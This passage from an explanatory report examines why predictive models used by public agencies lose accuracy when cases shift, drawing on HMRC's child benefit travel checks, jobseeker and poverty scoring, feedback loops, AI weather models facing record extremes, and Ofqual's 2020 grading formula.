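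The department told The Guardian that it could not comment in the period before the 2024 general election, so the article contains no official explanation. A tool that was slowly going out of date would normally find a smaller share of errors each year, but this one's share stayed close to a third for three years. The whole fall happened between the pilot and the first of those years. The pilot probably differed from full use in some way, although the pandemic also began around then and could have changed the claims all at once.

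In the same odds calculation, precision of 64% corresponds to odds of 1.78, and precision of 36% to odds of 0.56. If the tool's true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same, the odds that a claim was wrong must have fallen by the same proportion, about two-thirds, for example because the base rate went from 30% to 12%. Such a change would be remarkable across a whole national benefit, but much less surprising if the pilot had used an unusual group of claims.

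Even so, the tool may have been worth running. In 2021-22, every pound spent on full reviews saved £2.71. A success rate of a third isn't unusual for this kind of work either, since Britain's tax authority found fraud or error in around 40% of its enquiries into tax credits. But the forecast was wrong, and the department had used it to decide how many people it was reasonable to disturb.

### The child benefit checks

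That tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family has moved abroad. HMRC tried to find such families by matching data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) documents in unusual detail what happened between the pilot and the first rollout.

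In the pilot, from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office checked the sample against airline passenger records and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. Both departments knew these records were incomplete. Airlines submit them before departure, so a person who cancels a trip can appear to have left. The records also cover only flights, so a person who flies out and comes home by ferry can appear never to have returned.

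For this reason, experienced staff first looked up each match in the Pay As You Earn system, which records wages, and removed people who were evidently still working in Britain. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, suspended the payments immediately and asked the families to prove that they lived in the country. It judged 61% of the families ineligible. Based on this result, it expected the full programme to save about £14 for every pound spent.

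The rollout began in August 2025 with a different procedure. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not yet available, so it brought in temporary staff. The employment check requires judgement, for instance to tell a wage from a company pension. HMRC thought this too complicated for the temporary staff, so it moved the check from the start of the process to the end, after the payments had stopped. Operational staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, and no senior official was responsible for approving it. HMRC also sent an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area.

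The period covered by the Home Office's matching also changed, without anyone at HMRC deciding on it. The pilot had covered absences over the previous 12 months, but the rollout covered the previous five years. HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants who produced a match had stayed about the same, so nothing had seemed wrong. It remains unexplained why a period five times as long did not produce more matches.

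HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week until mid-September, then expanded quickly, reaching 5,240 in the week of October 20. The slow start gave little protection because families had a month to reply and HMRC's indicators measured compliance but not how claimants fared. HMRC therefore expanded before it had learned much from the first 2,000 cases. By mid-October, calls from parents, press reports and questions from members of Parliament had made the problem obvious. Some parents had cancelled their trips, and others lived in Northern Ireland and had come home through Dublin and across the land border. The longer period had also increased the risk of opening enquiries into claims for children born after the absence in question.

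At the end of October HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. It trained the temporary staff to do a simplified employment check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let other families confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The National Audit Office compared the results with the pilot's as of April 2026.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
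| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot's share is 54% here, rather than 61%, because the auditors included people the employment check had cleared, to treat both stages the same way. They still warned that the stages are not straightforward to compare because the procedure had changed so much.

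Moving the employment check explains much of the harm. In the pilot, most of those 5,327 families would probably never have received a letter, but in the rollout they lost their payments for weeks. The move cannot by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both figures include the people the check cleared.

HMRC attributes the fall to the telephone confirmations. The auditors agree that these probably lowered the standard of proof, and HMRC adds that the simplified employment check was less rigorous and tended to favour the claimant. If this is right, some of the families counted as eligible had moved abroad, and the 38% figure understates how well the matching worked. The pilot's figure may overstate it, because HMRC ended payments to families who did not reply, and its count of ineligible claims may therefore include people who lived in Britain but never dealt with the letter.

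The longer period could also have lowered the share of ineligible families by bringing in people who had spent a few months abroad years earlier and had since returned. The employment check cleared a larger share of the matches than in the pilot, as one would expect if more of the people matched were back at work in Britain. But a more lenient check would have the same effect, and it isn't possible to separate the two explanations using the published figures.

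HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, against the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. The shortfall came from finding fewer ineligible claims, which HMRC now estimates at about 9,500 rather than the expected 20,475, partly because it stopped opening enquiries in October. The saving per ineligible claim was almost exactly as predicted, at a little over £6,000. HMRC still expects the long-term benefits to broadly match its original estimate of £366 million over five years, but it has not yet updated that estimate or worked out what the repairs cost.

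HMRC resumed the checks in March 2026, opening at most 50 new enquiries a week, then at most 100 a week from the second half of April. At the higher rate, it would take more than four years to open as many enquiries as in the first rollout. Families now have at least a month to respond before HMRC suspends anything, and the employment check is back at the start of the process. The matching includes journeys by sea and through the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC removes cases in which the child was born after the absence. A separate team initially checked the handling of every case. Limits like these are a general safeguard for new systems, but HMRC applied them here after the first rollout had already caused harm.

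### Telling the causes apart

Unrepresentative training data is a well-supported cause only in Amsterdam, where the model learned from people already under suspicion. It cannot have been a cause at HMRC, whose matching rule had no training data. The Guardian's article on the housing benefit tool doesn't explain how the department chose the weights, so it is unclear whether training data was a cause there.

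A pilot can also mislead because the agency tries the system on the easiest cases. Suppose a department reviews the 1,000 claims with the highest scores and finds that 64% are wrong. It then reviews the next 9,000 and finds that 33% are wrong. The overall rate falls to 36%, although neither the tool nor the claimants have changed. The housing benefit figures are consistent with this explanation, but nothing published by The Guardian or Big Brother Watch shows how the department selected its pilot cases. HMRC's pilot used a random sample, which largely rules out this explanation there. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for HMRC's result, because with 3,656 enquiries it would change the figure by only a percentage point or two.

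The child benefit checks are the clear example of a changed procedure, and they also show how a change of staff can lead to one. At first, the temporary workers did not do the employment check at all, because HMRC had redesigned the process around what it thought they could manage. The pilot had measured how well the travel data and an experienced official's judgement worked together, but the rollout kept only the data. An agency that tests a machine-learned model with its best caseworkers and then gives it to new recruits runs the same risk, even if the model's scores are as good as before.

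While the rollout was still small, HMRC could have measured the effect of each change by having experienced staff handle a few hundred randomly chosen matches exactly as in the pilot. If the share of ineligible families among these matches was lower than in the pilot, the difference would probably have been due to the five-year period. Any further fall among the other matches would probably have been due to the new procedure.

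## How models go out of date when laws, economies and behaviour change

A model that gets through its rollout may stay in use for years. The Dutch benefits agency UWV has a model called the Work Profiler, which estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work. UWV developed the first version between 2007 and 2010 and did not replace it until 2018 (Wijnhoven, Dusseldorp and colleagues, 2023, *The Work Profiler*). Over that time, the economy will change and a parliament may rewrite the rules that shaped the training data. The model can also affect its own future data, because officials act on its scores.

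### When the law changes

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the accused person must wait for trial in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which uses the records of earlier defendants to estimate how likely the accused is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), a law review article, Logan Koepke and David Robinson argued that such scores become "zombie predictions" after bail reform. Reforms often bring practical help, such as text reminders of court dates. The model was trained on defendants without such help, so it tends to overestimate the risk for those who have it.

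Suppose 30 of every 100 released defendants with a certain record used to miss a hearing, and reminders cut this to 20. This is a concept shift, because the risk has changed while the defendants' ages, charges and records look the same as before. The model therefore still gives them a 30% risk. A judge who releases only people with a predicted risk below 25% would wrongly jail the whole group, and the error would stay hidden because people in jail have no chance to miss a hearing.

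Reform can also make scores too low. If a new law requires judges to release people they used to detain, the old records contain few outcomes for such people, and the model has to extrapolate. Koepke and Robinson reasoned from how developers build the tools, so they could identify the likely direction of the error but not its size.

A law may also redefine the outcome a model predicts. German law counts people as long-term unemployed after more than a year without work, and time on a training course does not interrupt the count. The Flemish employment service uses six months, as Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) note in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*. If a parliament cut the threshold from a year to six months, someone who found work after eight months would change from a success to a failure. As with the income limit for housing benefit, a program could relabel the old cases, because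 German records date each spell of unemployment to the day. Relabelling would not work for the old court files, because they can't show who would have come to court if someone had sent them a text.

Unlike most shifts, a change in statute comes with a published text and a start date. The agency can work out months ahead which features and outcomes the reform affects, and decide whether to relabel old cases, drop them or switch the model off. Kern and colleagues had German records going back to 1975 but used nothing from before 2010, because reforms between 2002 and 2005 had fundamentally changed how the employment service supported people and the records had gained new types of data.

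If the agency drops old records, it has to wait for new outcomes. If a reform takes effect in January 2027, the employment service will not have a full year of new outcomes until the end of 2028. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), another study of German jobseekers, allows for this delay by leaving a gap between the training period and the test period. The service can foresee the date of the reform, but for the first year or two it has to choose between a model of the old system and no model. The new data may also need careful handling, because, as Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out, a new policy can change how staff collect and label cases.

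### Jobseekers in a changing economy

Economic change rarely begins on a specific date. Kern and colleagues set out mainly to study fairness, but they provide some evidence on how much economic change matters. They trained one set of models on 120,000 spells of unemployment in Germany that began between 2010 and 2015, and another set only on spells from 2015. They tested both sets on the 89,710 spells in their data that began in 2016.

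Dropping the older records made little difference to the best model's performance. Its ROC-AUC was 0.770 when trained on six years of data and 0.763 when trained on one. Of the tenth of spells it ranked as riskiest, 37.4% lasted more than a year with six years of data and 36.3% with one. If the link between people's histories and their prospects had been changing fast, the older records should have made its predictions worse. The differences between men and women, and between Germans and foreigners, also stayed much the same, although the researchers had expected the shorter history to give the models less chance to learn old patterns of discrimination.

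This is decent but limited evidence of a stable period. The 2015 training set was only a sixth of the size, so having fewer examples may have cancelled out any gain from having newer ones. The models also never had to predict far ahead. A real service could not have built the 2015 model by January 2016, because people who lost their jobs in December 2015 had not yet been out of work for a year. The researchers had also removed the most obvious break in the data by starting in 2010.

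The first version of the Dutch Work Profiler was based on a study of people who claimed unemployment benefit in one region in 2008 and 2009, but UWV didn't put it into use nationwide until the end of 2015, according to the research institute TNO (2018). UWV later revised it, partly to use a representative national sample of current claimants. UWV (2018) reports that the new version, based on people who became unemployed in 2014 and 2015, correctly predicted for 70% of jobseekers whether they would return to work within a year. That figure doesn't show whether the old version had become less accurate.

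UWV invites people to an early interview if the model gives them less than a 50% chance of finding work within 12 months, according to the Algorithm Register's *Job scout* entry. A fixed threshold like this is more sensitive to the economy than a ranking, because a pure label shift leaves the ranking unchanged. In the German data, an average of 15.5% of unemployment spells a year became long-term between 2010 and 2015, but only 12.8% did in 2016. If this was a pure label shift, the odds correction from the Amsterdam example multiplies each person's odds of long-term unemployment by about 0.8, and a predicted risk of 50% becomes a real risk of about 44%. A service using the Dutch threshold would therefore invite everyone with a predicted risk between 50% and about 55%, although most of them would find work within the year. In a recession, the model would underestimate risk, and some people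 who needed an early interview would not get one.

### Poverty scores

In many poorer countries, the government has no reliable record of what people earn. To decide who receives a cash transfer, it may use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's spending per person from things an interviewer can easily see or ask about, such as the roof, the toilet and the number of children. Developers train the test's model on a sample survey that also records spending, then apply it to a register of households that might qualify. More than fifty countries use such tests and typically update them only every five to eight years.

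Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) measured this decay most directly in *Moving targets*, using surveys that returned to the same households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda between 2008 and 2019. They trained a model on some households in one round of a survey, used it to rank other households by their details from that round, and compared the ranking with what those households spent in later rounds. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year, depending on how much of the population the programme covered.

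For a programme that aims to reach the poorest 30% of households, a new test missed 37.1% of those it should have selected, and that share rose by 1.7 percentage points a year. In a district with 1,000 households and 300 places, the test would leave out 111 poor households at the start and about five more each year, reaching 137 after five years. Because the number of places is fixed, an equal number of better-off households would get the money instead.

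The rate varied widely, from 0.8 points a year in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda. Among earlier studies, one in Burkina Faso found a loss of about 2 points a year, while single-country studies in Bolivia and Sri Lanka found little decay over one to three years. The figure of 1.7 may be too high for later years, because the researchers fitted a straight line that starts from zero. If switching from one interview to another causes a one-off loss, for example because people answer inconsistently, the line spreads that loss over the years as if it were decay.

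Aiken and colleagues then measured the effects of an ageing model and ageing household data separately. Old household data reduced accuracy by 1.85 points a year, and an old model by only 0.65. Together these exceed the 1.7 points lost when both age at once, because a model suits data from its own period fairly well and the losses partly overlap. A five-year-old register entry may describe a couple with a cow who have since sold it and now have three children. Retraining the model doesn't help them, because the entry itself is wrong. More complex models started out slightly more accurate but lost accuracy at a similar rate.

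Some changes don't show up even in new data. The World Bank's Data Blog explains that housing, possessions and schooling barely change when a shock makes people poorer, so a model based on them predicts no change in poverty.

Separating the age of the model from the age of its data helps reconcile the poverty results with the German ones. A German jobseeker's work history is up to date when she registers, so only the model is old. A poverty register goes out of date along with the model, and the outdated register causes most of the decline in performance.

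### When predictions change the outcome

The Flemish employment service has used risk scores to help decide which jobseekers to contact first, according to *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023). If early contact works, some people with high scores find jobs quickly, and their scores then look like mistakes. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues named this general problem performative prediction. Ordinary training treats the distribution of cases as fixed, but here it depends on the model. Writing θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using it, the quantity to minimise is

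PR(θ) = E[loss(X, Y; θ)], where (X, Y) comes from D(θ)

PR stands for performative risk and E for the average. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases on which they are tested.

To see what happens when an agency keeps retraining, take a group of jobseekers who have a 40% risk of long-term unemployment if nobody helps them. Suppose the service gives more help to people with higher predicted risk, and each predicted percentage point lowers the real risk by half a point:

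real risk = 40% − 0.5 × predicted risk

Suppose the first model predicts that 40% of a group of jobseekers will become long-term unemployed. The service gives them a lot of help, and only 20% do. Developers retrain on that result, so the next model predicts 20%. The service then cuts back its help, and the real risk rises to 30%. With further retraining, the predictions go to 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and eventually settle at about 26.7%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. If each predicted point removed a full point of risk instead of half a point, the predictions would alternate between 40% and zero indefinitely.

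A stable model doesn't always have the lowest performative risk. In this example, a model that predicted 32.5% would be wrong about the group, since only about 24% would become long-term unemployed. Its average squared error would still be slightly lower than the stable model's, at 0.189 compared with 0.196, because the extra help makes long-term unemployment rarer and so easier to predict.

The stable prediction of 26.7% is accurate only while the help continues. If an official took this figure to mean that the group needed little help, and withdrew it, the risk would return to 40%. To avoid this, the service has to estimate what would happen to each person with and without help, which usually requires an experiment or strong assumptions about past decisions. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* notes that nobody has made a substantive case that risk predictions from ordinary records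 reliably show how well a labour-market programme works.

### When an agency sees only what it investigates

An employment service eventually learns how long each client stayed registered, but a tax authority finds unpaid tax only through audits, and a food inspector finds violations only in the restaurants inspected. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes selecting cases to check as a choice between using what an agency already knows and gathering new information. An agency that relies too much on old patterns may miss a new tax shelter, while one that explores too much wastes inspections.

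The first mistake can reinforce itself. In an invented example, a benefits agency has 10,000 claims from employees and 10,000 from self-employed people, and 10% of each group's claims are wrong. It can investigate 1,000 claims a year. Out of habit, staff choose 600 from the self-employed and 400 from employees, and find 60 and 40 errors. If the agency records every other claim as correct, its records show an error rate of 0.6% for the self-employed and 0.4% for employees. A model trained on these records ranks the self-employed as riskier, so the next year all 1,000 investigations go to them. Staff find 100 errors there and none among employees, which makes the model appear right.

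The agency could train the model only on investigated claims, which would show that both groups had the same error rate in the first year. But if it then stopped investigating employees, it couldn't detect changes in their error rate. A new rule on reporting overtime might double the rate to 20%, and the files would still show 10%. Investigating even 100 randomly chosen employees would probably reveal the change, since the agency would find about 20 errors instead of 10. However, it would have to investigate some people it had no reason to suspect.

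Predictive policing is the standard example of a feedback loop. Police send more patrols to a district that a model marks as high-risk, and the patrols make more arrests there regardless of the true crime rate. Those arrests then become training data, so retraining more often, the usual remedy for an outdated model, can strengthen the loop.

### When people learn the criteria

People may also change what the system records about them. If a jobseeker takes a training course because she knows that qualifications lower her risk score, the course may help her find work sooner, and the model can remain accurate. The model becomes less accurate when people change a feature without changing the outcome. Suppose that 60 of 100 households without a motorbike are poor. If 20 better-off households hide their motorbikes before the interviewer arrives, 120 households appear to have no motorbike, and the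 chance that one of them is poor falls from 60% to 50%. Honest households that would otherwise have just qualified may also lose their places to the ones that lied.

The Dutch Work Profiler relies partly on a questionnaire that asks people how they look for work and whether they think being unemployed has more advantages than disadvantages. A jobseeker could give optimistic answers to avoid an early interview, but she has limited reason to, because the interview is meant to help her and staff discuss the results with her. Someone committing fraud has much more to gain from misleading a system. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues report that some people and firms adapt to government enforcement systems to avoid detection, so those systems need continual updates.

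### Stable and unstable settings

Other things being equal, a jobseeker model should stay accurate for longer than a fraud model. Most of the data on a German jobseeker comes from official records, which makes it hard to fake. The employment service also sees how long each person stays unemployed, including those it ranked as low risk. Fraud investigators have neither advantage. A change in the law can still make either model inaccurate overnight.

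None of the studies of jobseekers and poverty tracks a model from year to year while a government uses it. Aiken and colleagues simulated programmes with survey data, and Kern and colleagues tested models that the German service had not adopted. The newer *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) uses German and Ethiopian records to compare design options for these systems, such as collecting more data or helping more people.

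*Validity of the work assessment triage tool* tested an existing tool on newer cases. The tool recommends rehabilitation programmes for injured workers who claim compensation. In a sample of 28,919 workers, its accuracy was 60%, lower than in an earlier group and lower than the 72% for clinicians' recommendations. Its sensitivity for selecting successful programmes was 0.13 and its specificity 0.87, so it was about as likely to select an unsuccessful programme as a successful one. The cases may have changed since developers built the tool, but the earlier test may also have overstated its accuracy.

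## Events with no precedent in the training data

Retraining a model on recent cases can help an agency keep up with gradual change, but not with an event that has never happened, such as a cyclone stronger than any on record or a school year without exams. Weather forecasting provides the clearest evidence on how models handle such events, because forecasters learn the outcome within days, a forecast doesn't change the weather, and researchers can compare AI forecasts with physics-based forecasts of the same storms.

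### Interpolation and extrapolation

A model interpolates when a new case lies among the cases in its training data, and extrapolates when the case lies beyond them. With one feature, such as age, extrapolating means going outside the range in the records. With two features, a case can be new even though each value is ordinary on its own. For example, the records may contain 25-year-olds with small savings and 60-year-olds with large savings, but no 25-year-olds with large savings.

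Mathematicians define extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training case. With hundreds of features, however, nearly every new case falls outside the hull, so this definition doesn't distinguish risky cases from the rest. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They count a case as extrapolation only if at least one variable goes beyond its range in the training data.

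A model usually gives no sign that it is extrapolating, because it is a formula that returns a number for any input in the right format. A decision tree whose highest split is at an income of €60,000 treats €300,000 exactly like €61,000. A linear model extends its line beyond the training data and may return an impossible value.

### A model that had never met a strong cyclone

Researchers can test how an AI model handles an unprecedented storm by removing comparable storms from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with the AI model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. FourCastNet predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one.

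FourCastNet's training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The researchers removed every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger cyclones have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms, and a quarter of the data overall. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting values.

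They then tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, which they treat as Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023. Each version produced 255 forecasts of Lee, from five trained models and 51 slightly different starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts from the version trained on strong storms showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. When strong storms were left out of the training data, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and staying above 980 hPa for five days.

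The 255 forecasts agreed on a moderate storm because none of the five models had a comparable storm in its training data. Forecasters often treat such agreement as a reason for confidence.

The result was the same for the other storms. The restricted models' forecasts barely went below 980 hPa, and when a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in training, the models predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. Ordinary tests would not have revealed this failure, because the restricted models did about as well as the full ones on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

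Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data one ocean basin at a time. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms still predicted that every Category 5 storm tested there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 they did about as well as the model trained on all the data. Models trained without strong North Atlantic storms did much better in that basin than models trained without strong tropical storms from anywhere.

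Training on other storms helped the models only when those storms were of the same kind. All the restricted models had trained on very low pressures outside the tropics, where deep winter storms are common. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas a tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released by condensing water. The winter storms therefore gave the models examples of very low pressure, but not of how pressure, wind and moisture are related in a tropical cyclone.

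### Dubai's rain, learned from elsewhere

The same group ran a second test on a real event. On April 16, 2024, the area around Dubai received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, but the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm. A third, FuXi, predicted the timing correctly but forecast less than 33 mm.

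In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) investigated how GraphCast had forecast the heavy rain in Dubai. They found many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. They then trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rain in those storms at 30 mm but left Dubai's records unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although the winds and pressure patterns were still right. They call this learning from other places "translocation" and found no evidence that GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's weaker storms.

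The experiment shows that GraphCast's forecasts for Dubai draw on training data from other regions. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because capping the rain removes examples of heavy rain and also trains the model to predict not much more than 30 mm from such storms.

A model can forecast an event badly even when its training data includes a precedent. GraphCast's training data included a storm with 126 mm of rain. The five wettest comparable storms of 2020 to 2023 brought 90 to 100 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts for them peaked at 30 to 60 mm. The researchers attribute part of this shortfall to smoothing. A model scores worse if it puts a small, intense patch of rain slightly in the wrong place than if it spreads the rain thinly, so training favours forecasts that spread it.

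When a town has its first big factory closure, an employment service can't count on national records of closures elsewhere to help as much as records from other places help in forecasting storms. Storms follow the same physics everywhere, but people's unrecorded circumstances differ from place to place, as the census comparisons showed.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested extrapolation on a much larger scale. For each month and each square of a grid over the world's land, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They then looked for places and times in 2020 that broke those records, and found 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave breaks records in many squares, so there were fewer separate events than these counts.

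The researchers compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the European Centre's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models mostly had smaller errors in ordinary weather, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every forecast range, most clearly a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further an event went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated it. The results for 2018 were similar. The researchers concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

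Two groups disputed that conclusion in October 2026. The AI models in the comparison give a single number, and training rewards them for predicting the average of what might happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 38°C tomorrow and a 20% chance of 43°C, and the record is 40°C. The best average is

0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 43 = 39°C

A forecast of 39°C can be the best possible average and still be four degrees too low if the temperature reaches 43°C. Such forecasts will always be too low if they are checked only on record-breaking days, whether or not the model's predictions are capped. HRES sometimes reaches the extreme because it calculates one possible course of the weather rather than an average. It is fairer to compare ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of outcomes. If 43°C had a 20% chance, a good ensemble of 50 would have about ten members at that temperature.

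*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and physics-based forecasts of record heat in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were above every member of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction that weather services routinely apply reduced the physics-based figure to 9% to 16%, but the corrected forecasts predicted records too often. On a score that counts both missed records and false alarms, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble three days ahead, and the corrected ensemble was 14% better.

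The systems ranked in the same order when compared with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, but all of them scored worse. The two AI ensembles missed 50% to 52% of station records entirely, and the physics-based one missed 62% to 63%.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year. All four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records, and their advantage on heat grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record. But at two days ahead, about 99% of the improvement at the record threshold for WeatherNext 2, one of the four, came from raising fewer false alarms when no record fell. When a heat record did fall, its forecasts were about 3% worse than the physics-based ones. Fewer false alarms are valuable to a city that opens cooling centres on a warning, but they don't mean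 the model is better at anticipating records. Results for wind were mixed, and the smallest of the four AI models did worse throughout.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the actual weather is reconstructed. In the Wessel comparison, two standard reconstructions, ERA5 and the European Centre's operational analysis, gave 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, and only 317,268 were in both. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the earlier test of HRES against the single-number AI models, which performed better on temperature depended on the reconstruction, but HRES was better at predicting the strength of record winds whichever reconstruction they used.

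In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the AI model WeatherNext 2 underestimated cyclones' peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. However, WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's location better than the ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025.

Newer models have closed the gap on temperature, and probably reversed it, but they have not closed it on the strongest winds. But none of these comparisons repeats the cyclone experiment. A temperature can be a record for London and ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on the whole world may be predicting London's record from similar weather elsewhere in its training data. It is not yet known whether the 2026 models could predict a storm stronger than any in their training data.

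### What weather services run in 2026

In July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) added an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts alongside its first AI model. It still runs its physics-based system, which has a finer grid, with points about 9 km apart instead of the AI system's 31 km. ECMWF calls the physics-based system "indispensable" for high-resolution forecasts. According to ECMWF's *Confirmation*, new versions of the AI and physics-based systems both went live on May 12, 2026.

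In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced three weather forecasting systems: a single AI forecast built on GraphCast, an AI ensemble with 31 members, and a hybrid that NOAA describes as combining AI and physics-based approaches. The single forecast uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based one, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The article also reports that the first version predicts cyclones' paths better than the physics-based model does, but their intensity worse. NOAA's *Change Log* (2025) instead describes that version's intensity forecasts as comparable to the physics-based model's.

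Both agencies would need physics-based models even if AI models outperformed them in every comparison. As *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) explains, physics-based models help produce the reconstructions that AI models learn from, and usually the starting conditions for each new forecast. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the May 2026 upgrade improved the physics-based system, which supplies the AI model's inputs, but made the existing AI model's forecasts worse. Developers caught this distribution shift because they could run the two systems together before the change. They tested ways of retraining the AI model on five months of data from the new system.

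### Grades without exams

Administrative agencies rarely have a second model built on different principles. In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of Covid-19, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. It used a statistical formula, which was not machine learning but, like machine learning, inferred new results from old ones.

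For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual took the school's spread of grades in that subject from 2017 to 2019 and adjusted it if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then gave out the grades in rank order. If the adjusted spread contained 10% A* grades, the top three pupils in a class of 30 got an A*. The teachers' predicted grades played no part in larger classes, but pupils in very small classes, which are more common in private schools, kept them.

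An exceptional pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned an A* was therefore unlikely to get one. The formula limited her grade for much the same reason that the restricted FourCastNet limited its forecast of Hurricane Lee's intensity.

Ofqual had tested its method on 2019 data, for which the true results were known. Teachers had not ranked their pupils that year, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. The test could therefore show how well a school's past results predicted its spread of grades in a normal year, but not how well teachers rank pupils or how to grade a pupil unlike earlier pupils at her school. The national results resembled those of earlier years, but this was little reassurance because the method was designed to produce that similarity.

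When the results came out on August 13, about 39% of A-level grades in England were lower than the teachers' predictions, mostly by one grade. After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades four days later. Pupils received their teachers' grade, or the calculated one if it was higher.

The teachers' predictions did not solve the problem either. They would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries, compared with about 25% in 2019. Some of that generosity is understandable. A teacher with five pupils who could each get an A on a good day may predict five As, but in a real exam one or two of them would have a bad day. Nobody can say whether the teacher's grade or the formula's was more accurate for an individual pupil, because the exams never took place.

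### Pandemic models

Forecasts of the pandemic itself also went wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a University of Washington model of Covid-19 deaths that repeatedly failed to match events, though many American policymakers had adopted it. Lockdowns changed how many people fell ill, and the supply of tests changed how many of the sick appeared in the data. Most of the models that worked predicted only five days ahead.

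Many American hospitals use a model from the records company Epic to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Andrew Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals before and after the hospitals' first Covid-19 cases. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled routine operations, yet daily alerts increased by 43%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

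Healthier patients had stayed away, which changed the mix of cases, and at the same time new patients arrived with Covid-19, which did not exist when Epic built the model but causes fever and rapid breathing, as sepsis does. Wong and colleagues counted the alerts but did not measure how many were wrong. Some were surely right, because severe Covid-19 can lead to sepsis, but nurses had to respond to every alert when they were already exceptionally busy. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

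## How government chatbots and agents fail on unfamiliar cases

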